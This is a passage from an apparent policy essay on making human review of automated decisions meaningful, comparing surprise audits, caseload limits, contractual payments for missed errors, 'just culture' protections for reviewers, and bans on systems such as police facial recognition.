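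Approval also cannot prevent every hollow review, because a bank could give its employees eight minutes per file during the test and 20 seconds after the supervisor had approved the system. The bank would still have the same incentive to save €57,500, so the supervisor would have to test again.

### Audits, caseload limits and promises to pay

Independent audits would make token review more likely to be discovered, because they don't depend on complaints. Suppose a regulator tested one bank in ten each year, without warning, by planting 100 wrong refusals among ordinary files. If the test almost always exposed token review and discovery cost the bank €1 million, a bank that relied on token review would face an expected cost of nearly €100,000 a year. Careful review would then be much cheaper. The employees' time for such a test costs about €600, although the regulator would also have to pay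 people to design realistic cases and protect real applicants.

A limit on caseload would instead remove the €57,500 that the bank saves through hollow review. If the bank may assign each employee no more than 60 files a day, it has to pay for eight minutes per file whether or not the employee uses them. An employee might still prefer to finish early, but her manager would have less reason to encourage it. The limit would have to vary with the type of decision, and some banks would respond by automating openly wherever the law allows it.

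Bauer considers a contractual solution, in which a company that supplies human review promises to pay if the review fails. Suppose 100 outputs are wrong and the company promises €1,000 for each one its reviewers miss. If they catch 90, it pays €10,000, but if they catch only 18, it pays €82,000. A company with careless reviewers could hardly afford to make the same promise.

It is uncertain how large a payment courts would enforce. English law allows a contractual payment to exceed the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human expertise as such an interest. The promise would also be made to the bank, which loses little when it wrongly refuses an applicant, so the bank might not demand one. Applicants could benefit more from a law that gave them the payment.

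### Protecting reviewers, and giving up on review

Protected authority makes it less risky for an employee to disagree. McClune argues in an opinion article that the systems in which reviewers work penalise the person who overrides them, and the Polish job centres give this view some support. The Platform Work Directive prohibits such reprisals in app-based work, but protection alone doesn't give a reviewer more time or reduce what her employer saves when she hurries.

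Wagner points to EU aviation law as a useful model. It promotes a "just culture", in which front-line staff should not be punished for actions that match their experience and training, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. In a bank, this would protect an employee who read the file and made an honest mistake, but not one who had enough time and never opened it. Wagner also wants liability to match control, so an employee with 20 seconds per file wouldn't bear most of the responsibility for a wrong refusal.

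If no affordable arrangement makes human review effective, Green would not let an organisation use a dangerous system just because a person signs off on its outputs. Green favours banning police facial recognition. Lazcoz and de Hert reach a narrower conclusion, that under the GDPR decisions without meaningful review would be unlawful only if no exception applied.

Banning the software can also do harm if the people who replace it make worse decisions. Suppose software approves routine refunds with very few errors, and reviewers overturn so many correct results that accuracy falls. The organisation would do better to automate the refunds openly and let people appeal to someone with enough time to hear them. If an algorithm recommends which children to remove from their families, and tests show that social workers can't recognise its mistakes, the agency should stop using its recommendations.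 Retraining the social workers would be justified only if a new test showed that it helped.
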